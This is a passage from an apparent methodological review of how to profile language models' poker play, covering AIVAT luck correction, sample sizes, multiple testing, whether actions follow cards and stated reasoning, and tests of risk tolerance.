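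Varying the seating is useful for a profile because how often a model enters a hand depends so much on its position. Dealing the same cards to different models also allows a direct comparison of their decisions. With the same pair of aces, models' results ranged from a loss of 72 chips to a gain of 467. But stacks carry over between hands in these games, so two models with the same cards may face very different decisions.

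### Subtracting luck with AIVAT

AIVAT (action-informed value assessment tool) estimates how much luck affected each hand and subtracts that amount from the winnings. It needs an estimate of what each situation is worth. Whenever a card is dealt, it adds the average value before the card to the winnings and subtracts the value after it.

Suppose two players are all-in before the river with 100 chips in the pot, and one of them wins with a quarter of the remaining cards. That player's share of the pot averages 25 chips. If a winning card comes, the player collects 100 chips and the correction is 25 − 100 = −75. If it doesn't, the player collects nothing and the correction is +25. The adjusted result is 25 chips either way. The correction averages zero, because 0.25 × (−75) + 0.75 × 25 = 0, so it removes noise without biasing the result towards either player.

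The value estimates don't have to be accurate. If the two outcomes are wrongly estimated at 80 and 10 chips, the estimated average before the card is 27.5. The adjusted results are then 47.5 and 17.5, which still average 25 but vary more than they would with correct estimates.

Burch and colleagues apply the same correction to the random choices of any player whose exact strategy they know. They also average the result over all the cards that player could have held, because the opponent couldn't see those cards and would have acted the same way. Together, these steps can reduce the number of hands needed more than tenfold.

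Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, used AIVAT when language models played 5,000 hands each against GTO Wizard's near-equilibrium program. The corrections reversed the apparent result for GPT-5.4:

| Step | GPT-5.4's result, bb/100 |
|---|---|
| Chips actually won | +29.1 |
| After averaging over the hands GTO Wizard could have held | +5.5 |
| After removing luck in the cards | −4.1 |
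| After removing luck in GTO Wizard's random actions | −17.8 |

The correction likewise changed Claude Opus 4.6's result from winning 20.9 to losing 20.4. Without it, both models would have appeared to beat a program that plays far better than they do.

Estimates of how much AIVAT reduces variance differ widely. Provost and colleagues report that it cuts the standard deviation to a third, so about a tenth as many hands are needed. *PokerSkill* reports a roughly 30-fold reduction in variance. In *AV-AIVAT*, Li, Chen and Huang (2026) found a median reduction of 54-fold across 15 runs of language-model agents, with a range from 24 to 86. GPT-5.4's result fits the larger figures better. Its adjusted result has a standard error of 3.7 bb/100. If the unadjusted error were only three times as large, a 47-point correction would be more than four standard errors, which is very unlikely. With a 54-fold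 reduction in variance, the same correction would be less than two standard errors.

The main results table by Provost and colleagues also uses different margins of error for different models. It gives one standard error for the three leading GPT models but 1.96 standard errors for Claude and Gemini, which makes the GPT results look about twice as precise as they should relative to the others. On the 95% scale, GPT-5.4's margin rises from 3.7 to 7.3 bb/100.

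AIVAT is much less useful when language models play one another, because nobody knows their exact strategies. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, explain that AIVAT then reduces to MIVAT, an older method that corrects only for luck in the cards. In earlier tests of heads-up no-limit poker, MIVAT cut the standard deviation by up to about 23%, which means roughly 40% fewer hands are needed for the same precision.

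The value estimates must also not depend on the hands they correct. Kim and Sandholm deliberately broke this rule on 10,000 hands between the poker program Pluribus and human professionals. By fitting the estimates to the data, they made all 14 players appear to win at least 200 bb/100, which is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss. They could also appear to prove that the same player was both a winner and a loser. Li and colleagues show that the estimates can be improved during a match, as long as each hand is corrected using estimates based only on earlier hands.

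AIVAT does nothing for an entry rate or an aggression factor, because it corrects chips and leaves the record of actions unchanged.

### Rare actions

The precision of a 3-bet rate depends on the number of chances to re-raise. The example model re-raised three times in 40 chances, a rate of 7.5%. The simple formula gives a margin of 8.2 points, which would allow a negative rate. The Wilson interval, which handles small counts better, runs from about 3% to 20%, so the model could be re-raising too rarely or far too often.

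A count of zero is also weak evidence that a model never takes an action. If the action doesn't occur in *n* independent chances, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. A model that doesn't 3-bet in 40 chances might do so up to 7.5% of the time.

Poker Arena's minimum counts for rare actions are low. For a share near 50%, the margin of error is 31 percentage points with ten bets of one type and 22 points with 20 bluffs. Grok 4's bluffing score is based on only six bluffs. At the rate it bluffed, measuring its success to within 10 points would have taken about 16,000 hands.

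Dividing the hands by seat or by phase of an episode also widens the margin of error. A thousand hands at a seven-seat table leave about 143 per seat, so the margin on a 20% entry rate rises from 2.5 to 6.6 percentage points.

### Many tests and repeated checks

A profile contains many figures, and some differences will look significant by luck. Rong and colleagues compared self-play with mixed tables by running two tests for each of six models, with a threshold of 5%. If nothing had changed and the 12 tests were independent, they would still have had a 46% chance of at least one significant result. They found four, two each for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, but the two rates tested for each model tend to move together, so these are closer to two findings than four. The chance that two or more of the six models would cross the threshold by luck is only about 3%, so at least one of the shifts is probably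 real.

The risk of false positives grows with the number of models. Ten models make 45 pairs, and comparing every pair on ten measures produces 450 tests, of which about 22 would be significant at the 5% threshold by luck alone. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 45 tests, it widens the margins of error by about two-thirds, so reaching the same precision takes nearly three times as many hands. Researchers can reduce the number of extra hands needed by choosing a few main measures before the experiment.

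Checking the results repeatedly during an experiment is just as risky. Li and colleagues simulated 2,000 matches with no true difference in winnings. They checked an ordinary 95% interval after every hand from the 30th to the 5,000th and stopped each match at the first significant result. In 61% of the matches, they found a difference that didn't exist, typically after about 59 hands. The same would happen with entry rates if researchers stopped as soon as two models looked different.

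The simplest protection is to fix the number of hands in advance. Li and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, wider intervals designed to remain valid however often someone checks them. With their more efficient version, unadjusted winnings needed a median of 74 times as many hands as AIVAT-adjusted ones to reach the target precision. But that target was ±1 big blind per hand (±100 bb/100), which is too coarse to separate most models. The method also gave false positives in 10.4% of the simulated matches, about twice the intended rate.

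### Models that change during the experiment

Formulas for sampling error assume that the model stays the same throughout. Versions changed during Poker Arena's 27 days of data collection, so the averages that Singla and colleagues report may combine slightly different versions of a model under one name. Collecting more hands can make this worse if it takes longer. GPT-5.4's 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard took 636 hours of running time, or more than 26 days if the hands run one after another. Independent episodes can run in parallel and finish much sooner.

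If all the self-play games are run before the mixed games, a model update between them will look like an effect of the opponents. Alternating the two kinds of game spreads any change across both. Repeating a fixed set of hands at the beginning and end would help show whether the model had changed.

### How many hands to plan for

To find the count needed for a chosen margin *d*, the formula for a rate becomes

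*n* = *p*(1 − *p*) × (1.96 / *d*)²

The table applies this to the six-handed example model. Per 100 hands, that model has 40 chances to 3-bet and makes 45 post-flop bets, raises, calls and folds. The figure for bluffs uses Grok 4's rate in Poker Arena, and the figures for winnings use the rough heads-up estimate from Game Arena. The figures for rates would be higher if hands were correlated. *PokerSkill* reports costs of $70 to $300 per 1,000 hands for leading models, so a basic profile is affordable, but measuring winnings precisely without AIVAT could cost more than $25,000 per model.

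| Measure | Margin | Count needed | Hands to play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry rate of 24% | ±2.5 points | 1,120 hands | 1,100 |
| Entry rate of 24% in each of six seats | ±5 points | 280 hands per seat | 1,700 |
| 3-bet rate of 7.5% | ±2.5 points | 430 chances | 1,100 |
| Aggression frequency of 53% | ±5 points | 380 actions | 850 |
| Bluff success rate of 50% | ±10 points | 96 bluffs | 16,000 |
| Winnings, duplicate deals | ±10 bb/100 | 900 blocks of 100 hands | 90,000 |
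| Winnings, AIVAT with a tenfold saving | ±10 bb/100 | 90 blocks of 100 hands | 9,000 |

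## Checking that actions follow the cards and the stated reasons

Even a precise rate doesn't show why a model acts as it does. A model that enters 30% of its hands may be choosing them carefully, misreading some of its cards, or following a habit unrelated to the cards.

### Actions that ignore the cards

The simplest check on a hold'em log is to compare the model's entry rates for strong and weak hands. If it enters 30% of hands and ignores its cards, both rates will be close to 30%. In 1,000 hands, the strongest and weakest quarters contain about 250 hands each, so the margin of error on the difference is about 8 percentage points. A careful player enters most of the strongest quarter and almost none of the weakest, so 1,000 hands are enough to distinguish it from a model that ignores its cards.

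Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, ran a stricter check in games small enough to solve. They tested Qwen2.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and Mistral-Nemo, three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters. The models played Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and three other games with hidden information (Goofspiel, Liar's Dice and Dark Hex). Each model faced four opponents: a program that always bets, one that learned by playing itself, an equilibrium strategy, and a program designed to play as well as possible against equilibrium play. The main runs, at temperature 0 and without memory, produced about 1.2 million decisions, and a program scored every one.

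The program groups a model's decisions by seat and available actions. If the model took the same action for every prompt in a group, those decisions count as blind to the state of the game. A constant action isn't always a mistake, so Kingston and colleagues excluded cases where the equilibrium strategy's most likely action never varied either. They also excluded cases where the model never received two different prompts in the same seat. This left 38 of the 60 combinations of model, game and opponent. The model's action never varied with the state in 10 of them, varied in every group in 8, and varied in only some groups in the other 20.

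Nine of those ten cases were in poker. OLMo's action never varied in Kuhn poker against any of the four opponents, or in Leduc against the one that always bets. Mistral's never varied in Leduc against any of them. Qwen responded to the state throughout Kuhn poker, and at most 21% of its Leduc decisions were blind. Kingston and colleagues reversed the list of options to test whether the models were just picking the same place in it. Mistral still chose the same action in all 177 Leduc situations they compared, so its choice did not depend on the order of the options.

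Grading the quality of the moves would not have exposed the habit. In Kuhn poker, OLMo chose an action within 0.01 chips of the best one in 83% of its decisions, Mistral in 80% and Qwen in 78%, judged by the equilibrium strategy's values. Many choices in the game are ties at equilibrium, such as whether the first player bets or checks a King, so a player can ignore its card and still be right most of the time.

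The result is partly due to temperature 0, because always taking the most likely action can hide a model's response to its cards. A model that bets 90% of the time with a King and 60% with a Jack at temperature 1 would bet every time with both at temperature 0.

When Kingston and colleagues repeated the experiment at temperature 0.2, the number of cases with a constant action fell from 16 of 46 to 5 of 50. Both counts include cases where the equilibrium action was constant too. OLMo's blind share in Kuhn poker fell from 100% to zero. These figures may exaggerate how much play changed. If the program counts every action taken, one random departure would break a constant pattern, even if the model still bets as often with a Jack as with a King. Comparing how often the model bets with each card would avoid this problem.

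Memory also made constant actions less common. Kingston and colleagues gave the models a one-line summary of earlier play and, in a further condition, added a transcript of recent hands. The share of constant actions, this time pooled over both seats, fell in 9 of the 13 pairings of model and game that could be tested. With the transcript, Mistral's share dropped from 100% to 17% in Leduc, and OLMo's dropped from 100% to 29% in Kuhn poker.

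The models may have used the history, or the longer, changing prompt may have disturbed a fixed response. Kingston and colleagues could have separated these explanations by testing a prompt of the same length with no history, but they didn't. At temperature 0.2, memory reduced the share in only 4 pairings. Kingston and colleagues take this as support for the second explanation, but many shares were already near zero at that temperature, so they had little room to fall.

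With an earlier wording of the prompt, Mistral always took the same action in Kuhn poker and OLMo's action mostly varied, the reverse of the later result. Whether a model varies its action therefore depends on the prompt and temperature as well as the model.

These results may not carry over to frontier models. Kingston and colleagues tested no reasoning models and limit their claims to models of this size. In the hand charts that Provost and colleagues drew for much stronger models, actions clearly depend on the cards. Against a raise, GPT-5.3 3-bet only its very best hands and called with almost all the rest. An opponent who sees the 3-bet can therefore infer what GPT-5.3 holds, a weakness nearly opposite to OLMo's.

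### Stated beliefs and actions

A model can respond to its own cards and still act in a way that doesn't fit its beliefs about the opponent's cards. Kingston and colleagues tested this by questioning the model after each decision. In a separate call, they showed it the same state without its action and asked for the probability of each thing the opponent might be hiding. They then computed the best action given those probabilities, assuming equilibrium play for the rest of the hand.

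In Kuhn poker, for example, a player with the Queen who faces a bet should call if the chance that the opponent holds the Jack is above 25%, which is also the chance at equilibrium. If the model estimates a 40% chance and folds, the fold is inconsistent with its estimate, and the estimate is also too high by the equilibrium standard.

Random actions would also match a model's stated beliefs some of the time, so the useful measure is how much more often than chance the model's actions match them. In combinations of game and opponent where fewer than half of a model's decisions were blind to the state, Qwen's actions matched its beliefs 19 percentage points more often than random actions would have, Mistral's 17 points more often, and OLMo's 4 points less often. The Mistral and OLMo figures each come from only four such combinations.

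These are the results for the two poker games, including the cases with mostly blind decisions:

| Model and game | Decisions blind to the state | Actions that fit the stated belief | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Kuhn | 0% | 63% | 50% |
| Qwen, Leduc | 0–21% | 62% | 47% |
| Mistral, Kuhn | 0–37% | 67% | 50% |
| Mistral, Leduc | 100% | 55% | 48% |
| OLMo, Kuhn | 100% | 52% | 50% |
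| OLMo, Leduc | 63–100% | 58% | 46% |

Mistral beat chance in Leduc even though its action never varied with the state. A fixed action can be correct more often than a random one, so a score above chance means little until the first check has shown that the model's actions respond to the cards.

The beliefs themselves were poor. On average across all the games, a model would have had to move 25% to 29% of its stated probability to match the equilibrium figures. It would have had to move only 17% to 18% if it had kept to the odds at the start of the hand.

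Kingston and colleagues describe the mismatch as a behavioural inconsistency and make no claim about what the models believe internally. The belief prompt assumes an opponent who can't be exploited, while the action prompt describes no particular opponent, so a model could reasonably answer the two with different players in mind. The best action is also computed for equilibrium play, so a model that correctly exploits the opponent who always bets can be marked inconsistent. A fairer test would describe the same opponent in both prompts, which Kingston and colleagues plan to do next.

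### Written reasons and actions

Many experiments also record the reasoning a model writes before it acts. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, examines this reasoning in Leduc and limit hold'em. Eight models played 100 games against each of several conventional poker programs. The study identifies three recurring flaws: reliance on rules of thumb, factual errors, and a "knowing–doing" gap, in which a model's action differs from the one its reasoning supports.

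To measure the flaws, GPT-4.1-mini scored 20 samples of reasoning from each of five models on a scale from 0 to 2, where 2 is best. These are the scores for limit hold'em:

| Model | Principles, not rules of thumb | Factual accuracy | Action matches reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 1.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.70 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.03 | 1.52 | 1.85 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.95 | 1.61 | 1.87 |
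| o4-mini | 1.57 | 1.65 | 1.88 |

The gap between reasoning and action was the smallest of the three flaws. Even the weakest model usually followed its own reasoning, but that reasoning was full of errors. The top three models can't be ranked on consistency, because a difference of 0.03 over 20 samples is less than one point in total.

The study also gives a perfect 2 on every measure to 20 samples of "professional" reasoning, which the researchers generated with GPT-5 in a professional style rather than collecting from human players. They cite these scores as evidence that the judge agrees with people, but a judge that gave everything full marks would produce the same scores.

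The printed examples need checking too. In one, GPT-4o held the king of spades and the ten of clubs, concluded that the best decision was to call, and answered "fold", which clearly contradicts its reasoning. The study illustrates the gap between reasoning and action with another hand, in which Qwen2.5-3B supposedly recognised that it should fold but raised anyway. But in the printed reasoning, the model described the two of clubs and the ten of hearts as a "suited connector", meaning two neighbouring cards of one suit, and concluded that it should raise. Its action therefore followed its reasoning, and its mistake was misreading the cards.

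A model's reasoning can sound better without its play improving. In another experiment in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on expert-style explanations and then through games against itself. In Leduc, its score for principled reasoning rose from 0.95 to 1.89, but its factual score barely moved, from 0.86 to 0.88. The model then lost about 447 chips over 400 games against the conventional programs, compared with 292 before training. A version that learned from a solver's feedback instead lost only 179, though its score for principled reasoning was almost the same, at 1.93. Luck affects results over so few games, but the scores for principled reasoning would not have predicted this difference in losses.

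*TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared each model's explanation of a decision with two other views of the same decision. Six language models played no-limit hold'em at tables that also included rule-based players. Before acting, each model explained its choice and stated its hand strength, attitude to risk and goal. It also kept numerical ratings of its opponents on traits such as aggressiveness. A language model auditor and a separate set of fixed rules then each checked the explanation against the action and figures such as equity and pot odds.

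Across 2,427 decisions, the auditor judged that 31% of explanations before the flop were rationalisations, compared with 61% on the flop and 65% on the river. The fixed rules flagged fewer, from 15% before the flop to 39% on the river. The word "rationalisation" overstates what the test shows, since the models wrote their explanations before acting. The category includes contradictions, but also explanations that are vague or leave out something important. Vague or incomplete explanations may become more common simply because later decisions are harder to explain in a sentence or two.

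The auditor also flagged 77% of explanations for high-risk actions, compared with 38% for other actions. The fixed rules flagged all 278 high-risk actions. The risk itself probably triggers those rules, so their flags aren't independent evidence that models explain risky bets less honestly.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the models used their ratings of opponents. They raised or lowered the aggressiveness ratings in the prompt, asked for the decision again, and found that 15% to 32% of actions changed. But repeating the original prompt changed 15% to 29% of actions, even at a temperature of 0.2. For DeepSeek-V3.2, raising the rating and lowering it both reduced folding by about five percentage points.

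Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the ratings influence play, because about 89% of outcomes were consistent with the expected direction. If that figure counts unchanged actions as consistent, random changes alone would produce about 87%. The evidence that the models acted on their ratings is therefore weak. An analyst should repeat the same prompt several times before attributing a changed action to a change in the cards, the opponent or the wording.

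### Misread cards

Written reasoning is more useful for finding misread cards. Provost and colleagues read GPT-5.3's reasoning and found that the model mistook suited cards for unsuited ones, or the reverse, in about 2% of its hands. The mistake usually occurred before the flop and persisted through the hand. They saw the same kind of error in every language model they tested but give a rate only for GPT-5.3.

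In one hand, GPT-5.3 held the queen of diamonds and the nine of spades, written as Qd9s. It described them as Q9s, a suited queen and nine, and decided to call. The notation probably caused this error, because "s" stands for both "spades" and "suited". All five suit errors that Provost and colleagues print, two by GPT-5.3 and three by Claude Opus 4.5, have a spade as the second card. If the errors were unrelated to notation, a random sample of five would show this pattern about one time in a thousand. Writing the suits as words or symbols would be an easy test of this explanation.

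An error rate of 2% can't explain much of a playing style. Even if every mistake turned a fold into an entry, the entry rate would rise by only two percentage points. The effect could be larger for rare actions. If a model 3-bets 5% of the time, misreading unsuited hands as suited could account for a noticeable part of that rate.

Misreading ranks or boards is potentially more serious, but Provost and colleagues don't report how often it happens. GPT-4, now a very old model, mistook an eight and a seven for an eight and a six, and wrongly identified five of a kind on a board with three fives. Claude Opus 4.5 once misread an eight on the board as a second king.

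A separate quiz on reading cards may miss such errors. In 2025, Silver Bulletin's *ChatGPT is shockingly bad at poker* reported that OpenAI's o3 model, while narrating a simulated hand, split the pot between two players even though a third had beaten them both with a pair of nines. When asked only which hand won on that board, o3 answered correctly. To count misreadings, an experimenter should therefore ask the model to name its hand in the same reply as its action.

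### Using the reasoning as secondary evidence

The style labels in a profile should come from actions. A model that writes about patience and discipline but plays half its hands at a six-seat table is a loose player. Basing labels on explanations would be especially risky for play after the flop, where the auditor in TriEx found fault with most explanations.

The reasoning is most useful for decisions that look odd in the log. If a model raises with a very weak hand, its explanation may show that it misread a card, meant to bluff, or intended a different action than the one it returned. The analyst can verify a misread card directly, but a motive is harder to confirm, whether the analyst reads the explanation or leaves it to a judge, as Poker Arena does for bluffs. The motive therefore needs support from the model's other actions. For example, a model that bluffs on purpose should bluff more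 often when opponents are likely to fold.

When misread cards are common, the analyst can calculate each rate with and without the misread hands. If a 30% entry rate falls to 22% without them, much of the model's apparent looseness comes from reading errors.

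## Testing whether a style shows tolerance for risk

A model may fold most of its hands because it is averse to risk, because it has misread or undervalued its cards, or because folding is correct. Rong and colleagues treat low entry and raise rates as risk-averse and high ones as risk-seeking, but these rates alone don't distinguish between those explanations. To test whether a style shows tolerance for risk, a researcher needs situations in which the explanations lead to different choices.

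### Expected gain and utility

Risk tolerance is the willingness to accept more variable outcomes for the same, or a slightly higher, expected gain. Economists describe it with a utility function, which assigns a value to every stack the player might end up with. The player picks the action with the highest average utility. If utility is proportional to chips, only the expected gain matters and the player is risk-neutral. The player is risk-averse if each extra chip adds less utility than the one before, as with a logarithm, and risk-seeking if each adds more.

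Suppose a player on the river can pay 100 chips to win 200, with equity of 0.40:

expected gain = 0.40 × 200 − 0.60 × 100 = 20 chips

standard deviation = √(0.40 × 180² + 0.60 × 120²) ≈ 147 chips

A risk-neutral player calls, whatever its stack. For a player with logarithmic utility, the answer depends on the stack:

| Stack | Average utility of calling | Utility of folding | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
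| 1,000 | 0.40 × ln 1,200 + 0.60 × ln 900 = 6.917 | ln 1,000 = 6.908 | Call |
| 300 | 0.40 × ln 500 + 0.60 × ln 200 = 5.665 | ln 300 = 5.704 | Fold |

This player calls with a stack above about 490 chips and folds with a smaller one. Calling is equivalent to a certain gain of 10 chips when the player has 1,000, and to a certain loss of 12 when the player has 300.

A player who wrongly estimates the equity at 0.30 also folds, because the call then seems to lose 10 chips on average. The log would record the same fold for both players, so one fold isn't enough to tell why a player folded. Changing the stack can help distinguish them, because the player with the wrong equity also folds with 1,000 chips.

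Risk tolerance also differs from aggressiveness, because an aggressive action can be less risky than a passive one. Suppose the pot on the river is 100 chips and a player will win half the time if both players check. Checking earns 50 chips on average, with a standard deviation of 50. If the opponent folds to a 50-chip bet nine times in ten, betting earns 85 chips on average, with a standard deviation of 45, even if the bettor loses whenever the opponent calls. Conversely, a calling station (a player who calls often and rarely raises) can take large risks without ever raising.

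### Raising the blinds

Rong and colleagues tested how models respond to risk by increasing the big blind from 10 chips to 50, 100 and 200, while every player kept a starting stack of 1,000. All of these games were self-play, with 30 blocks of 100 hands at each level. They numbered the levels from 1 to 4 and fitted a straight line to each model's rates. The slope is the change in percentage points per level, so multiplying it by three gives the fitted change from the lowest blinds to the highest:

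| Model | Entry rate, slope | Raise rate, slope | Entry rate, total change | Raise rate, total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.26 | −0.12 | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | −2.18 | −0.82 | −6.5 | −2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −3.91 | −2.46 | −11.7 | −7.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −4.75 | −3.06 | −14.3 | −9.2 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −4.67 | −2.22 | −14.0 | −6.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.28 | −3.72 | −6.8 | −11.2 |

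If the hands are independent, the margin of error on a slope is roughly 0.5 to 0.8 points. Gemini's slopes are therefore indistinguishable from zero, while the other five models clearly entered fewer hands as the blinds rose. Claude, Xiaomi's MiMo and DeepSeek reduced their entries most and also raised much less. GPT-5.4 still entered many hands but raised far fewer of them. Rong and colleagues call GPT-5.4's pattern selective de-escalation, meaning that the model still enters uncertain situations but increases the risk less often.

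The straight line does not show where the changes happened. It treats the fivefold increase from 10 to 50 chips as one step, the same as each later doubling. A model could also tighten at first and loosen later, and the slope would average the two changes. The data published by Rong and colleagues include the rates at every level, so an analyst can check this.

### Correct play with a short stack

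A bigger problem is that higher blinds also change correct play. A stack of 1,000 chips is 100 big blinds at the first level but 20, 10 and 5 at the others. The experiment would have isolated the stakes if the stacks had grown in proportion to the blinds. With a big blind of 200 and stacks of 20,000, a risk-neutral player should play exactly as it would with a big blind of 10 and stacks of 1,000.

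Published charts suggest that players should open more hands, not fewer, when stacks become very short. In the table, the ordinary opening rates come from Poker Skill's *Poker charts* for six-handed games and the short-stack rates from Poker Skill's *Push/fold charts by stack depth (5bb to 20bb)*:

| Seat | Ordinary opening raise | All-in with 5 big blinds |
|---|---|---|
| First to act | 14.3% | 24.3% |
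| Cutoff | 25.5% | 45.1% |
| Button | 43.3% | 54.4% |
| Small blind | 33.0% | 83.1% |

With 10 big blinds, the rate for the first player is 17.9%. The comparison is rough because the short-stack charts are for tournaments, which often have antes and fuller tables. But the direction makes sense, because winning the blinds uncontested adds 7.5% to a stack of 20 big blinds and 30% to a stack of five, according to Poker Skill's *push fold strategy*.

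The change varies with stack depth. Poker Academy's *Short stack poker strategy* gives solver results for a nine-handed table with antes, where the first player opens 15.6% of hands with 20 big blinds and 13.9% with 15. At both depths, the solver raises to two big blinds and never goes all-in from that seat. Some tightening at moderate depths can therefore be correct, but a chip-maximizing player would not keep tightening steadily all the way down to five big blinds.

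The overall raise rate should change less than the opening rates do, because when the early seats open more hands, the late seats get fewer chances to open. Suppose all six players follow the charts, and the second seat, whose rate is missing, opens about a third of hands at five big blinds. Each player then opens about 13% of hands with ordinary stacks and 16% with five big blinds. Re-raises add perhaps three points with ordinary stacks but none with five big blinds, because nobody can re-raise an all-in bet from an equal stack. The correct overall raise rate is therefore about 16% in both cases, and a risk-neutral player's slope should be close to zero.

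GPT-5.4 raised about 21% of its hands at the lowest blinds. The fitted drop of 11 points puts that rate near 10% at the highest blinds, well below the estimate of 16%. Its entry rate fell only from about 45% to 38%, so with a stack of five big blinds it entered more than a quarter of its hands by calling without raising. Some of these were probably correct calls of an all-in bet, but the copies it played against raised too rarely for such calls to account for most of them.

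GPT-5.4's frequent calling looks more like poor short-stack play than a dislike of risk, since a cautious player would have entered fewer hands. A call of 200 chips puts a fifth of the stack at risk and gives up the chance to win the blinds immediately. Fearless River's *K♦10♣ Under the Gun, what do you do here?* advises players with 10 big blinds or fewer to go all-in or fold, and not to limp or call raises. An article posted on Hugging Face describes a solver that mostly limps on the button with 14 big blinds, but limping there gains hardly anything over raising.

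The declines for Claude, MiMo and DeepSeek are harder to interpret. They go against the charts, but the charts assume that players care only about expected chips. Suppose a player on the button goes all-in for 1,000 chips at blinds of 100 and 200. Both blinds fold half the time. Otherwise, the big blind calls and the player wins 40% of the time. The all-in gains 70 chips on average:

0.50 × 300 + 0.20 × 1,100 − 0.30 × 1,000 = 70

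A player whose utility is the square root of its stack would still fold, because its average utility is 27.2 if it goes all-in and 31.6 if it folds. A player with logarithmic utility would never risk its whole stack, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The three models' lower rates could therefore reflect real caution as well as ignorance of short-stack strategy.

The hands a model stopped playing can help separate these explanations. A mildly risk-averse player gives up hands that barely make a profit, while a confused player may also fold hands that make a large one. Single hands can help too. In one that Rong and colleagues print, a copy of DeepSeek raised to 600 of its 1,000 chips before the flop and got one call. On a flop of five, six and seven, the other player bet its last 400 chips into a pot of 1,400. The raiser folded, although it needed only 18% equity to call. Even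 against the opponent's two queens, an ace and a king would have had about 26%. Neither caution nor boldness explains both the raise and the fold.

### Why a constant rate is ambiguous

Gemini's near-zero slopes also have more than one explanation. Rong and colleagues warn that a model may look stable because it is well calibrated or because it is insensitive to risks that should matter. They add that a model already playing few hands has less room to cut back.

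The comparison with the charts suggests that a flat line may be good play, if the correct raise rate barely changes between 100 and five big blinds. Gemini would still have to play different hands at different stack sizes. According to Card Player, a player on the button with 16 big blinds should be more likely to raise with a king and a five of different suits than with a seven and a five of the same suit. The suited hand is better with deep stacks because it often needs the turn and river to make a straight or flush, and short-stacked players see those cards less often.

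Gemini's range charts at 100 and five big blinds would therefore show more than its rates do. If it replaced suited connectors with high cards at five, it was adjusting to stack size, but if it played the same hands at every level, it probably wasn't.

### Cutting one player's stack

In another experiment, Rong and colleagues kept the big blind at 10 chips and cut one player's stack to 500 or 100, while the other five copies of the model kept 1,000. They ran each condition 10 times. Most models entered fewer hands with a short stack. MiMo cut back most, followed by Claude and DeepSeek, while Qwen changed only slightly. GPT-5.4 still entered many hands but raised less with 100 chips, and Gemini again hardly changed. Rong and colleagues conclude that the models became more cautious rather than more desperate when they had fewer chips to lose.

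This result has the same problem as the blinds result, because stacks of 500 and 100 chips are 50 and 10 big blinds deep. It is also debatable whether the short-stacked player faced more risk, since the most it could lose in a hand fell from 1,000 chips to 100. A loss became larger only relative to its stack, and the stacks seem to have reset before the next hand. The prompt didn't tell the models about a reset, so they may have tried to protect chips they would have got back.

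The reduction also changed the other five players' prompts. The prompt includes an "effective stack", which normally means the most that two players can bet against each other. In one printed hand, the prompt gave a player with 1,000 chips an effective stack of 100, even though only one of its opponents was short-stacked. The program apparently used the smallest stack still in the hand. If the other players relied on that number, they too may have played differently, which would have changed the opposition the short-stacked player faced.

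One of MiMo's hands again suggests weak short-stack play. On the button with 100 chips, it raised to 25 with a queen and an eight, then called a re-raise to 40. It checked the flop and folded to a bet on the turn, losing 40% of its stack with a poor hand. The advice to go all-in or fold with a short stack is meant to prevent this.

The two experiments allow one useful comparison. A player has 10 big blinds both with 1,000 chips at a big blind of 100 and with 100 chips at a big blind of 10. If a model plays more cautiously with 1,000 chips, the size of the stakes may affect its play. The comparison isn't perfect, because the opponents also have short stacks in one experiment and mostly deep ones in the other.

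### Matching the expected gain

A cleaner test gives the model decisions with the same expected gain but different variance. These three river calls all gain 20 chips on average:

| Cost of calling | Chips to win | Equity | Standard deviation | Value to a logarithmic player with 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 0.60 | 37 | +19 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.40 | 147 | +10 |
| 400 | 800 | 0.35 | 572 | −119 |

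The last column is the certain gain or loss that the player would value as much as the call. A risk-neutral player makes all three calls, while a logarithmic player folds to the largest bet. The calls are on the river, so no later betting can change the gain or the variance.

The expected gain alone doesn't rule out a mistake in estimating equity. All three calls need equity of one-third to break even, and the largest exceeds that by less than two percentage points. A risk-neutral player who underestimates its equity by five points would also fold only to the largest bet. The experimenter should therefore state the equity in the prompt, then repeat the test with only the cards. If the model calls when given the equity but folds when it has to estimate it, the fold comes from a poor estimate.

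The test should also include calls that lose 20 chips on average, since only a player who likes risk would knowingly make them. Varying the stack while keeping the bet the same would show whether the model's decisions depend on how much of its stack it could lose. The prompt needs to state the goal, whether chips carry over to the next hand, and whether losing the whole stack ends the game.

The test needs only about 80 trials of each decision for an 80% chance of distinguishing a call rate of 80% from one of 60%. The trials should use different cards with the same equity, because a model may give the same answer every time it receives an identical prompt.

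### Choices between lotteries

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) used this approach outside poker. It offered models a choice between a certain number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens, with nothing otherwise. It varied the certain amount from 5 to 15 tokens and repeated the question 50 times at each amount. A model's certainty equivalent is the amount at which it takes each option half the time. A risk-neutral model scores about 9.5 instead of 10, because the amounts are whole numbers and a model that accepts a certain 10 tokens switches from the gamble to the certain option between 9 and 10.

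OpenAI's full-size models moved towards risk neutrality over time. The certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Rewording the question or reordering the options hardly changed the answers of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. Presenting the certain amounts separately instead of together changed Claude Opus 5's answer by about 1.5 tokens.

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are stable because they calculate the expected value of each option and choose the higher one. Older models were more risk-neutral when they could reason in writing before answering, which fits this explanation. In the poker experiments by Rong and colleagues, a model that had to act immediately may have seemed cautious only because it couldn't do the calculation.

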